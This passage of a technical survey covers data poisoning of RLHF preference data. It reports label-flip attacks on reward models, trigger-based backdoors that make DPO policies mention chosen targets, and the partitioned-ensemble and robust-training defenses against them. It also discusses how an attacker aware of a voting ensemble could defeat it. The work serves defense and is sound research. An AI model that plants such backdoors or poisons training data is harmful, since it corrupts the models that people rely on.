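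| Labels flipped | Safety, random flips | Safety, chosen flips | Chat, random flips | Chat, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 91.3 |

With about 102,000 comparisons, 0.5% is roughly 510 flips. Flipping that many at random did no measurable harm to safety, but flipping deliberately chosen ones more than doubled the error rate, from 7.7% to 16.9%. The score for ordinary chat barely moved, and when 5% of the comparisons were flipped, it was slightly higher than without the attack. In a model with three billion parameters, flipping 5% similarly lowered the safety score from 94.9 to 75.1 while the chat score rose from 89.1 to 90.5.

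Scoring safety and other sensitive topics separately would therefore catch this attack, which a general test might miss. This works only if the test comparisons come from outside the poisoned pool, because a model that has learned the planted preference will match the planted labels, which may raise its measured accuracy.

Shi and colleagues attacked single reward models, so their results don't show whether splitting the data would help. If the 510 flips were spread evenly over 20 shards, each shard would have about 26 among its 5,100 comparisons, which is still 0.5%. The benefit would depend on whether 26 flips affect an ensemble member trained on one shard as much as 510 affect a model trained on all the data.

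### An attack on 20 policies

To test a partitioned ensemble, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of HH-RLHF using a method from PoisonBench. They rewrote the preferred responses to mention one of four targets (immigration, Trump, Starbucks or Tesla) and added the trigger "What do you think?" to the prompts. They then compared one DPO policy trained on all the data to an ensemble of 20 policies, each trained on its own shard, that voted on every token.

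Attack success is the share of answers to triggered prompts that mention the target, minus the same share for a model trained on clean data. The table shows this difference in percentage points, first for the single policy and then for the vote. The sampling temperature was 0.8.

| Target | OLMo-1B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen1.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 15.7 → 0.0 | 3.3 → 0.4 | 40.5 → 2.9 |
| Trump | 47.0 → 1.9 | 5.9 → 1.6 | 32.3 → 1.5 |
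| Starbucks | 37.1 → 3.0 | 8.4 → 0.9 | 11.9 → 0.2 |
| Tesla | 48.9 → 5.7 | 13.3 → 1.1 | 31.1 → 1.9 |

The vote reduced attack success in all 12 cases, and in another 12 at a temperature of 0.25. For OLMo and Tesla, the attack also affected prompts without the trigger. On those prompts, the single policy's rate of mentions differed from the clean model's by 26 percentage points, while the ensemble's differed by about 6.

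The certificates don't guarantee this result. HH-RLHF has about 160,000 training comparisons, so the attack poisoned about 16,000. If the split spread the poisoned comparisons evenly, each of the 20 members trained on about 8,000 comparisons, 800 of them poisoned. The attack could then have corrupted all 20 members, but the certificates hold only if at most nine are corrupted. Each shard would also have had the same share of poison as the whole dataset, so dilution would not explain the result.

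### Why the vote may have helped

The ensemble's members trained for less time and on less data than the single policy, and the ensemble combined their outputs by vote. Each of these differences could have weakened the attack.

#### Shorter training

As in the certification tests, the single policy trained for 5,000 steps and each member for only 250. This makes the comparison fair in terms of computation, but the attack has to change the behavior of individual members, and each had only one twentieth as much training in which to learn the poisoned behavior. For OLMo, a member processed about 20,000 comparisons, counting repeats, of which 2,000 were poisoned, while the single policy processed 400,000, of which 40,000 were poisoned.

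The learning rate rose over the first 100 steps and then fell gradually toward zero, so it averaged about half its peak for both a member and the single policy. Added up over all steps, a member's learning rate was therefore one twentieth of the single policy's. Training used AdamW, in which the size of each update depends mainly on the learning rate, so a member probably stayed much closer to its starting model, which had not been trained on the poisoned data.

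If so, it may also have learned less from the honest comparisons. The attack results show only how often the policies mentioned the targets, not how helpful or harmless their answers were, so even an ensemble that had learned nothing would have had an attack success of about zero.

Rando and Tramèr's attack, which needed a second pass of PPO to succeed with 3% poison, also suggests that training time matters.

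#### Voting on sampled words

A vote can suppress a planted behavior even when every member has learned it. Suppose that at some point in an answer, each member produces the planted word 30% of the time and one ordinary word otherwise. A single policy would produce the planted word in 30% of its answers. If 20 members vote independently and ties go to the ordinary word, the planted word needs 11 votes to appear.

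| Chance that one member chooses the planted word | Chance that the vote does |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 60% | 76% |

The calculated drop from 30% to 2% does not depend on splitting the data. Twenty copies of one poisoned policy would produce the same drop, as long as each copy sampled its word independently. Members that mention the target in different places or with different words would divide their votes among different words and weaken the attack further.

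The last row is more worrying because voting makes the attack stronger once each member is more likely than not to choose the planted word. In all the tests by Ghitu and Wicker, attack success against the single policy was below 50%, so the tests covered only the range in which voting is likely to help. Other attacks, such as the one by Sanderson and colleagues on DPO, have had success rates far above 50%.

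The results at different temperatures suggest that sampling explains part of the drop. Lowering the temperature makes a policy choose its most likely words more often, much as a vote does. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.25 reduced the single policies' attack success in all 12 cases, for example from 48.9 to 34.2 points for OLMo and Tesla. But the ensemble reached 2.8 points at the lower temperature, where identical copies would rarely disagree, so its members had probably learned the attack less well than the single policy had.

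#### Fewer poisoned examples

Wang and Feizi offer a third explanation, tested on images: some attacks become weaker when the dataset shrinks, even if the poisoned share stays the same. They call this "poisoning overfitting," meaning that the model memorizes its few poisoned examples without learning a rule that carries over to new inputs. If an attack depended only on the share, every member would learn it as well as a single model does, and splitting would give no protection beyond the certificate.

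The researchers used a dataset of about 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. They put a black square in the center of some training images, changed the labels of those images to one chosen class, and measured how often the model classified new images with the square as that class. They tested two squares, one 16 pixels wide and the other a single pixel.

| Square | Poisoned images | One network | Vote of 4 | Vote of 16 |
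|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 32 | 70.3% | 56.9% | 22.5% |
| Large | 128 | 95.0% | 92.2% | 83.5% |
| Large | 384 | 98.3% | 96.5% | 97.3% |
| Large | 3,843 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Small | 384 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Small | 1,281 | 67.4% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Small | 3,843 | 80.9% | 66.9% | 2.1% |

Splitting the data among 16 members cut the small square's success rate from 67.4% to 0.4% with 1,281 poisoned images, even though each member had about 80 of them and the certificate could cover at most eight changes. But 16 members made almost no difference against the large square once there were 384 poisoned images. About 24 poisoned images among each member's 80,000, or 0.03%, were enough for the attack to succeed.

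For the small square, the number of poisoned images per member predicts the attack's success rate better than their share of the training data does. Three members with 1,281 poisoned images in total had about 427 each, as did nine members with 3,843. The share was three times as high with nine members, but the attack succeeded 16.9% of the time, compared with 15.5% for three. The large square fits this pattern less well. The attack succeeded 70.3% of the time against a single network with 32 poisoned images, and 92.2% of the time against a vote of four members with 32 each. The share seems to matter here too, or the vote amplified an attack that most members had learned.

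These experiments don't isolate the effect of dataset size either. Wang and Feizi compared votes with a single network trained on all the data, but used narrower member networks as the number of members grew, to save computation. With 16 members, the vote classified only 18.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 52.5% for the single network, so some of the protection may have come from narrower networks learning less of everything.

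It is also uncertain how much of this carries over to the 20 policies. Each had about 800 poisoned comparisons, four times the number of malicious examples in the main tests by Hillel and colleagues. Their attack was different, but it succeeded with fewer examples, so a shortage of poisoned examples is a less convincing explanation here than short training or the vote itself.

#### Experiments that would separate the causes

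Ghitu and Wicker don't report attack success for a single policy trained on one shard, although the ensemble already contains 20 of them. That would be the easiest control to add. A few more would separate most of the possible causes:

| Model to test | Training | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|---|
| One member, without a vote | One shard, 250 steps | The effect of the vote |
| One policy | All data, 250 steps | The effect of shorter training |
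| One policy | One shard, 5,000 steps | The effect of having less data |
| 20 copies of the poisoned policy, voting | All data, 5,000 steps | The effect of voting without splitting |

The vote would have added no protection if one member alone had an attack success of 6 points for OLMo and Tesla, but it would account for most of the protection if that member had 40 points. If a single policy trained for 250 steps on all the data resisted the attack just as well, a developer could avoid running 20 models for every answer.

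Each control also needs a measure of usefulness, such as how often people prefer its answers to those of the untuned model. Otherwise, the model that has learned least will look best. In the third control, 5,000 steps on one shard would repeat each comparison about 50 times, so the policy might memorize the data.

### An attacker who knows about the vote

The attack on the 20 policies was designed for a single model, and the black squares weren't adapted to an ensemble. An attacker who expected the models to vote would look for behavior that a member can learn from its small share of the poisoned data and that most members would then express in the same way. The large black square shows that some planted patterns are this easy to learn, at least in images. Wang and Feizi suggest studying attacks that avoid poisoning overfitting.

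Beyond the certified budget, a low success rate for one fixed attack can be misleading. A better test would let the attacker adapt to the number of members and the voting rule, then report success rates for several amounts of poison to find the point at which most members learn the behavior, because protection may disappear quickly there. In the image tests with 16 members, increasing the number of poisoned images with the large square from 32 to 128 raised the success rate from 22.5% to 83.5%.

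Before training a full ensemble, a developer can train one member on a deliberately poisoned shard to check whether the poison is likely to defeat the vote. If that member reliably learns the planted behavior, the other members probably will too when their shards contain similar poison, and the vote is then more likely to reproduce the attack than to stop it.

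## Choosing the number of shards: data, accuracy and computing

A developer who adds shards to withstand more bad comparisons needs to know how small a shard can be before the reward model trained on it stops being useful.

### The largest share of bad data a vote can withstand

Suppose a developer splits $n$ comparisons into $m$ shards of $s = n/m$ comparisons each. Even a unanimous vote withstands fewer than $m/2$ changed members, apart from ties, so the share of bad comparisons it can provably withstand is limited to

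$$\frac{k}{n} \;<\; \frac{m/2}{ms} \;=\; \frac{1}{2s}.$$

The limit depends only on shard size. It is 0.5% with 100 examples per shard, as in Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling test. HH-RLHF has 160,800 training comparisons, so their 20 preference shards held about 8,040 each, which gives a limit of 0.006%.

Collecting more data doesn't raise this share unless the shards also get smaller. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models trained on 26 million curated pairs. Split into shards of 8,040, those pairs would train about 3,230 members. A unanimous vote would then withstand roughly 1,600 bad pairs instead of nine, but that is still only 0.006% of the data.

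Published attacks poison a much larger share of the data. The table shows how small the shards would have to be for even a unanimous vote to protect against each attack.

| Attack | Share of bad data | Shards must be smaller than |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, most extreme case | 0.3% | 167 comparisons |
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model only | 0.5% | 100 |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, lowest share | 1% | 50 |
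| Sanderson and colleagues, against DPO | 2% | 25 |
| Fu and colleagues | 3% | 17 |

The limit is much higher when the data is split by annotator. With $a$ annotators per shard, the same argument gives a limit of $1/(2a)$ of the annotators. In the earlier example, 100 annotators with 2,000 comparisons each are split into 20 shards of five people, so the limit is 10%. A unanimous vote withstands poisoning by nine annotators, who together supply 18,000 comparisons, or 9% of the data. If the same dataset were split by comparison, the vote would withstand nine poisoned comparisons, or 0.0045% of the data.

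So a certificate can cover attacks of the published sizes if the bad comparisons come from a few identifiable people, but not if strangers add them to a public dataset that has no record of contributors.

### What combining members can recover

Splitting costs surprisingly little when the goal is just to estimate an average. The standard method is median-of-means: average the values in each shard, then take the median of those averages. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a single value. By Chebyshev's inequality, a clean shard's average misses the true value by more than $4\sigma/\sqrt{s}$ at most one time in 16. The median can miss by that much only if at least half of the shard averages do. If an attacker has spoiled a quarter of the shards, a third of the clean ones must miss too, and Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of that below $e^{-m/10}$. Otherwise,

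$$|\text{error}| \;\le\; \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{s}} \;=\; 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}.$$

To withstand $k$ bad values, the developer can use $m = 4k$ shards, provided that $m$ is at least about 50. The error bound is then $8\sigma\sqrt{k/n}$, which grows with the square root of the fraction of values that are poisoned. Without an attack, if the shard averages follow a bell curve, the typical error is only about 25% larger than that of the plain average of all $n$ values.

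A reward model is more complicated than an average, because training on little data causes systematic errors as well as random ones. Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2012), in *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization*, studied what happens when each of $m$ machines fits a model to its own shard and the developer averages the fitted weights. Under certain conditions, the mean squared error is of the order

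$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{s^2}.$$

The first term comes from random error. Each member's variance is about $1/s$, and averaging $m$ members divides it by $m$, giving $1/n$, the same as training on all the data. The second term comes from bias. Each member's estimate is off by about $1/s$ in the same direction, so averaging doesn't reduce it. The bias is negligible as long as $m$ is below $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 400 shards for HH-RLHF.

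That figure is probably far too optimistic for reward models. The theorem requires a smooth loss with a single well-defined minimum. A linear scoring layer on frozen features can meet this condition, since its Bradley-Terry training is a form of logistic regression. But an 8-billion-parameter model may produce about 4,000 features, and with only 400 comparisons, some choice of weights will almost always fit every label perfectly, so the loss has no minimum. Zhang and colleagues also give an example with a less smooth loss, where averaging many shards has an error of the same order as using one.

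They propose a correction for the bias. Each machine also fits a model to a random part of its shard, say half, where the bias should be about twice as large. If $\theta_1$ is the estimate from the full shard and $\theta_2$ is the estimate from half of it, then $2\theta_1 - \theta_2$ cancels most of the bias. This reduces the second error term to $1/s^3$. A partitioned ensemble could use the same correction without weakening its certificates, because each member needs only its own shard.

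No such correction helps with a pattern that is too rare for any member to learn. Suppose 1,000 of the 160,800 comparisons concern doses of medicine. With 20 shards, each member gets about 50 of them, but with 400 shards it gets two or three and will mostly follow the biases of its base model. Voting averages out random errors but amplifies any bias the members share. If each of 401 members is independently right 55% of the time, the vote is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right 45% of the time, the vote is right only 2% of the time.

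### Accuracy lost in tests

Wang and Feizi measured the loss on the same photographs they used in their attack tests. The table shows how often a single member and the whole vote chose the right class.

| Shards | One member | Vote | Loss compared with one model on all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% | – |
| 3 | 32.9% | 35.9% | 16.6 points |
| 4 | 24.0% | 32.1% | 20.5 |
| 7 | 18.6% | 26.0% | 26.6 |
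| 9 | 15.4% | 23.6% | 29.0 |
| 16 | 10.9% | 18.3% | 34.2 |

Even with three shards, accuracy fell by almost a third, and voting recovered at most about 8 points. The members' networks were also narrower, but that explains little of the loss. With four shards, each network was half the usual width, and a network of that width reached 50.7% when trained on all the data.

The loss was smaller on an easier task. When a prediction counted as correct if the right class was among the top 100, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 92.7% with three shards and 83.2% with 16. Wang and Feizi conclude that members need to be accurate themselves for the vote to be accurate, and they suggest a rule for the largest workable number of shards, the data-to-complexity ratio:

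$$m_{\max} \approx \frac{\text{size of the dataset}}{\text{examples one model needs to reach the target accuracy}}.$$

A developer can estimate the denominator by training single models on small parts of the data, which takes much less compute than training several complete ensembles.

Reward models should lose less accuracy than these image classifiers, which had to learn 1,000 classes from scratch. But Ghitu and Wicker leave out the baselines needed to measure the loss. For tool calling, they report no result for a single model tuned on all 50,000 examples. For the preference ensembles, they don't compare the ensembles' answer quality with that of a single DPO policy trained on clean data.

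### How much data a reward model needs

The best recent evidence comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on these labels, and measured how much the large model's score rose when they optimized responses against the small ones. The gain grew roughly as

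$$\sqrt{\min\{\log n,\; K\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, the limit on how far the policy may drift from its starting point. The formula fitted well for reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with and without noisy labels.

In this formula, learning from $n$ comparisons seems to help about as much as picking the best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve, which lies about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the average. The theory behind the formula has $\log(pn)$ in place of $\log n$, where $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. A small $p$ means that comparisons on one prompt help little on another.

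If the formula held exactly and the KL budget weren't the bottleneck, a member trained on one HH-RLHF shard would get the following share of the gain from the full dataset.

| Shards | Comparisons per shard | Share of the gain, $p = 1$ | Share of the gain, $p = 1\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8,040 | 87% | 77% |
| 100 | 1,608 | 78% | 61% |
| 400 | 402 | 71% | 43% |

These numbers are encouraging for moderate splits, but they are extrapolated for a single member, and nobody knows the right value of $p$ for HH-RLHF. They also describe the gain from optimizing responses, not accuracy on comparisons. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a policy trained against members with small shards should probably stay closer to its starting point.

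The reward models in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) improved gradually and needed 40,000 deliberately chosen comparisons to match training on the complete dataset without such selection. By that standard, a shard of 8,000 comparisons is too small.

Developers can also try to get more out of each comparison. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026), a linear scoring layer on a frozen model reached the same accuracy with 2,048 comparisons in which the preferred response was the best of 16 as with 8,192 ordinary comparisons. Shards could then be a quarter of the size, which would raise the limit on the certified share fourfold. The experiment used another reward model to pick the best of the 16 responses, but a human annotator would need much more time to do this than to make an ordinary comparison.

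*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses signs of how strong a preference is, such as how quickly the annotator answered. On synthetic data, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61–83% of the comparisons. It ranks response times only within groups, such as one annotator's answers, so it would fit well with splitting the data by annotator. An attacker could answer quickly to make a false preference look strong, but the certificate already allows for this.

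Letting a model choose which comparisons to collect next is riskier. As with later rounds of data, one bad label could influence every shard unless each ensemble member chooses comparisons only for its own shard.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 160,000 comparisons and a single reward model that agrees with a trusted test set 72% of the time. The developer trains one member at each of four shard sizes and gets the accuracies below, which are invented for illustration. If each of $m$ members is right with probability $p$, the right response leads by $m(2p-1)$ votes on average. The last column shows half of this lead.

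| Shards | Comparisons per shard | Accuracy of one member | Bad comparisons withstood, unanimous vote | At the average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 7,619 | 69% | 10 | About 4 |
| 101 | 1,584 | 66% | 50 | About 16 |
| 401 | 399 | 61% | 200 | About 44 |
| 1,601 | 100 | 54% | 800 | About 64 |

Very different votes can produce the same average lead, so the last column does not establish that it is best to use as many shards as possible, even though it seems to favor that. For example, the 401 members are right 61% of the time. If each had an independent 61% chance of being right on every pair, the vote would almost never be wrong, which isn't believable when a single model trained on all the data reaches only 72%. At the other extreme, all the members could be right on the same 22% of the pairs and guess on the rest. The vote would then be right 61% of the time, and most of its verdicts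 would have small margins.

Training a second member helps to tell these cases apart. Two members would agree on about 52% of the pairs in the first case and 61% in the second. The image results are closer to the second case, so one member's accuracy is the safer estimate of the ensemble's accuracy.

Suppose the developer is willing to accept 68%, and a member needs about 5,000 comparisons to reach it. The data-to-complexity rule then allows 32 shards, or 31 to avoid ties. The average lead would be about 11 votes, enough to withstand five bad contributions. To withstand $k$ at the average lead, the developer needs

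$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k+1}{2p-1}.$$

For $k = 10$ and members that are right 67% of the time, this means about 63 shards of 2,540 comparisons each. The extra protection lowers accuracy by about one percentage point.

Ten shards may be plenty if the developer splits the data by annotator and expects a few saboteurs, although ensemble members trained on different people may disagree more. If the developer splits by comparison instead, an attacker who plants 1% of the comparisons adds 1,600, which is more than any ensemble in the table can withstand, even with a unanimous vote.

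### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) suggests that a completely different defense couldn't do much better with the same data. The conjecture is that if the most efficient learner needs $q$ clean examples to get an input right, then no defense can withstand more than $n/q$ bad examples in a dataset of size $n$, up to a constant factor.

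Suppose there are 100 equally common inputs, and knowing the label of one doesn't help predict the labels of the others. A learner needs roughly 100 examples to have a good chance of seeing a particular input. To change the answer for that input, an attacker needs to alter at most the 1% of the data that concerns it. So the more data a learner needs, the smaller the share an attacker must poison.

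If the conjecture is true, voting over shards is close to optimal. A developer with the most efficient learner can train $n/q$ useful members, and their vote withstands a number of bad examples proportional to $n/q$. A stronger defense then requires members that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tried this with data augmentation, a standard technique that trains on altered copies of each image. Members needed half as much data to reach the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a quarter to a third as much on traffic signs. Using correspondingly more shards roughly doubled the certified attack size on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

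Mathematicians have since proved related limits for attackers who know which input they want to change. They measure the complexity of a family of models by its VC dimension $d$, the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) showed that when some model in the family fits the clean data perfectly, the best achievable error is proportional to $d\eta$, where $\eta$ is the poisoned share. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proved that with noisy labels, the best achievable increase in error is about $\sqrt{d\eta}$. If $d = 10$ and $\eta = 0.01\%$, the error and the increase are 0.1% and about 3%, ignoring constants. For a large neural network, $d$ is so big that neither formula is much use for judging a realistic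 attack.

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture overestimates the power of attacks meant to do general damage, because the poisoned examples that change one answer may not change another.

The conjecture also doesn't seem to hold for noisy preferences. Suppose 51% of people prefer A to B, and the developer has 160,000 labels for this one pair. A majority vote of about 4,100 labels is right 90% of the time, so the conjecture suggests a limit of around $160{,}000/4{,}100 \approx 39$ bad labels. But if all the labels are counted, A wins by 81,600 to 78,400 and still wins after 1,599 flips. This gap grows without limit as opinion gets closer to an even split, so a constant factor can't explain it. Wang and colleagues' complete proofs concern noise-free labels. For classes that follow bell curves, they prove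 only a lower limit on the data a learner needs, which leaves room for this exception.

Splitting those labels into 39 shards would also give a weak certificate, covering at most 19 bad labels. The certificate understates the ensemble's robustness, mainly because it is calculated as if one flipped label could change a member's vote, when a typical member would need dozens.

### Looking inside the members

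Mohgaonkar and colleagues drop that assumption. Their method, EnsembleCert, calculates how many label flips it would take to change each member's vote, then finds the fewest total flips that would change the ensemble's result. Finding that total is fast even with many members and classes. Calculating the flips for each member is hard for ordinary neural networks, so they use an approximation in which extremely wide networks behave like simpler models called kernel methods.

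With strong enough regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training labels, one of these methods reduces to a vote of the training labels, each weighted by the similarity between its image and the test image. Suppose five labels contribute 4, 3, 2, 2 and -1 to the score for the winning class, a total of 10. Flipping the first label lowers the total to 2, and then flipping the second as well lowers it to -4. The attacker needs two flips to change the prediction, because no single flip lowers the total by more than 8.

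This weakens the case for using many shards. On CIFAR-10, at least half of the correctly classified test images withstood 219 flips with 10 shards but only 173 with 1,000 shards. On handwritten digits, the figures were 356 flips with 12 shards and 82 with 1,200. With 10 shards, the ordinary certificate can cover at most five flips. The limit of $1/(2s)$ doesn't apply here either, since 219 flips are 0.44% of the CIFAR-10 training labels and $1/(2s)$ is 0.01%.

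Sometimes the best number of shards was one. When the task was to distinguish ones from sevens, a single model trained on all the data had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at an attack size where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero.

These results depend on strong regularization, which makes each member hard to change. With weak regularization, more shards improved the guarantee. The certificates cover only label flips and are exact only for infinitely wide networks. The method could suit a reward model with a linear scoring layer on frozen features, if attackers can change labels but not texts. The developer would have to check how much the regularization reduces accuracy.

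### What the ensemble costs to train and run

The computing needed for training is usually manageable because each member trains on only its own shard. For the tool-calling test, Ghitu and Wicker trained and deployed 500 members in under two hours on one graphics processor.

Training an ensemble can even take less time than training a single model. Wang and Feizi divided the width of their networks by $\sqrt{m}$, which cuts the computing per image by a factor of up to $m$. Training took 5.3 hours for the single model and 2.9 hours for all 16 members. In theory, classification time should have stayed constant, but very narrow networks use the hardware less efficiently. Classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds with 16 members and 14 seconds with the single model, at the faster of two settings.

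Language models are harder to shrink because each ensemble member has to start from an existing pretrained model. When picking the best of several responses, the 0.6-billion-parameter *Skywork-Reward-V2* model scored 68.8% and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.2%. Thirteen of the small models need about as much computing as one large model, but each would score more than seven points lower even before the split reduced its training data.

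The main computing burden is running a large ensemble. Ghitu and Wicker's system took 150 seconds to produce an answer when its 500 members ran one after another on a single processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for the untuned model. Running all the members in parallel would cut the time to about 0.3 seconds, but the total work would stay the same, so the developer would need far more hardware.

Small adapters solve the storage problem. An adapter of the size used in the tool-calling test adds less than 1% to the number of weights in a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix, so hundreds of members can share one copy of the base model. But adapters don't save much computing, because an adapter in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, and each member then needs its own pass through the network.

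Members can share computing if they differ only in the last layers. In one variant, Ghitu and Wicker trained only the last three of the model's 16 layers, so the system could run the first 13 once for all 500 members. This made answers up to 5.9 times faster, but accuracy fell from 67% to 54%.

Each member of a reward-model ensemble only has to produce a score, so all the members can share one large frozen model and each train only a linear scoring layer. The large model then processes each response once, and each member's score takes a few thousand multiplications, so running five hundred members takes barely more computing than running one. A developer can find out whether such simple members are accurate enough by training one on a single shard.

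## Robust training that keeps the data together

A single model trained on all the comparisons avoids the two main drawbacks of splitting, which are the accuracy lost to small shards and the computing needed to run many members. Such a model can also come with a guarantee, usually a limit on how much damage an attack can do. A partition certificate instead rules out any change to one particular output.

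### Trim-K: removing the comparisons with the most influence

Yang, Xu and Lai, who had studied how to attack DPO with label flips, propose a defense in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. It applies to a simple class of policies called log-linear:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\theta \cdot \psi(x,y)}.$$

Here $\psi$ is a fixed function that turns a prompt and response into a list of features, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$.

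For one comparison, let $v = \psi(x,y^+) - \psi(x,y^-)$, and let $z$ be the quantity inside the sigmoid in the DPO loss. The gradient is $-\beta(1-\sigma(z))\,v$ with the original label and $\beta\sigma(z)\,v$ after a flip, so a flip adds $\beta v$ to the gradient whatever the current weights are. The length $\beta\|v\|$ is the comparison's impact. The developer can calculate it before training, even if an attacker has already flipped the label, because a flip only reverses the sign of $v$.

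Trim-K Robust-DPO removes the $k$ comparisons with the largest impact, meaning those where a flipped label could do the most harm, and trains on the rest. It doesn't try to detect which labels were flipped.

Let $q_1 \ge q_2 \ge \dots \ge q_n$ be the impacts in order. Under any attack with at most $k$ flips, the gradient differs from that of ordinary DPO on the complete clean data by at most

$$\Delta = \frac{k\,q_{k+1} + (q_1 + \dots + q_k)}{n} + \frac{k\,q_{k+1}}{n-k}.$$

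The first term is the price of discarding $k$ comparisons, which the developer pays even without an attack. The second covers the flips that survive, each with an impact of at most $q_{k+1}$. If training stays in a region where the loss has a curvature of at least $\mu$, the errors can't build up indefinitely, and the final weights are within $\Delta/\mu$ of the clean ones. For every prompt, it follows that

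$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{attacked}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{clean}}\big) \;\le\; \frac12\left(\frac{\Delta}{\mu}\right)^2.$$

The bound depends on the share $k/n$, so the number of flips it covers grows in proportion to the dataset. It also holds against an attacker who knows the defense. But it can be so loose that it rules out almost nothing. With 384 features, $\beta$ and all the impacts equal to 1, and a budget of 1% of the data, $\Delta$ is about 0.03. The curvature is at most 1/1,536, because the comparisons must cover 384 directions and the logistic loss contributes a factor of at most 1/4. The KL bound is therefore above 1,000.

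#### What happened in tests

The main tests used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit. A small frozen text model supplied 384 features, and the policy chose among 100 existing responses instead of writing its own. The attacker flipped 30% of the labels, either at random, on the comparisons with the largest impact, or in a pattern meant to push the policy toward a chosen target.

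Some of the methods in the table add a penalty that keeps the weights near their starting point. The last two rows represent two families of defenses described in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). One family assumes a particular kind of label noise, and the other guards against the worst data distribution within some distance of the observed one. The figures are KL divergences from the policy that clean data would have produced, so lower is better.

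| Training method | Random flips | Largest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Distributionally robust DPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons it removes, but it did worse than no defense against the targeted attack. There it removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons, so about a quarter of the remaining labels were wrong, and it discarded many informative clean comparisons. Adding the penalty helped a lot, but the penalty alone achieved most of that improvement. The correction for random noise was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones.

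The penalty can also move the policy further from the clean policy. In a smaller test on 6,000 HH-RLHF comparisons, with a different KL measure, a targeted attack on 5% of the labels moved both ordinary DPO and Trim-K 0.015 away from the clean policy. With the penalty, both ended up 0.039 away. Most published attacks poison 5% of the data or less, so at realistic attack sizes this defense may change the policy more than the attack does.

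Trim-K may also remove comparisons a developer particularly needs. A large impact means the two responses have very different features, which could well be true of a refusal and a harmful answer.

The proof doesn't extend to ordinary language models, where the effect of a flip changes as the weights change. In a preliminary test with 30% targeted flips on a network with eight hidden units, Trim-K with the penalty reached 0.115, compared with 0.141 for the penalty alone and 0.213 for ordinary DPO.

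### R3M: limiting the pull of each label

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every comparison but let the model treat some labels as mistakes. Their method, R3M, gives comparison $i$ its own offset $o_i$ and minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) + o_i\big) + \lambda |o_i|.$$

A large offset accounts for a label that contradicts the scores, and the penalty $\lambda$ discourages using offsets everywhere. The best offset raises the score gap to $\log(1/\lambda - 1)$, or is zero if the gap is already that large. Using this offset adds almost no computation and caps the gradient from each comparison at $\lambda$.

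With ordinary training, a wrong label on a pair with a gap of 2 cancels about seven correct ones. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the cap reduces the wrong label's gradient from 0.88 to 0.1 and a correct label's from 0.12 to 0.1, so a wrong label cancels only one correct label.

However, R3M can't distinguish mistakes from minority opinions. If 80% of people prefer A to B, ordinary training gives a reward gap of 1.39. With $\lambda = 0.1$, R3M would give a gap of about 3.7, because it discounts the other 20%. Since the policy's odds grow exponentially with the gap, the larger gap could make a moderate preference look overwhelming.

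The paper's theorem covers a finite table of prompts and responses, and Bukharin and colleagues state that it extends to linear rewards. With $k$ corrupted labels and $d$ scores to learn, the average squared error in the score gaps is at most a constant times

$$\frac{k + d}{n}.$$

Up to about $d$ bad labels make little difference to the bound. Beyond that, the error grows with the share of bad labels, and it approaches zero with more data only if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset.

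The theorem uses a penalty so strong that every offset is zero, because raising an offset by one adds one point to the penalty and lowers the rest of the loss by less than one point. It therefore describes ordinary Bradley-Terry training with bounded scores and doesn't show that the offsets help.

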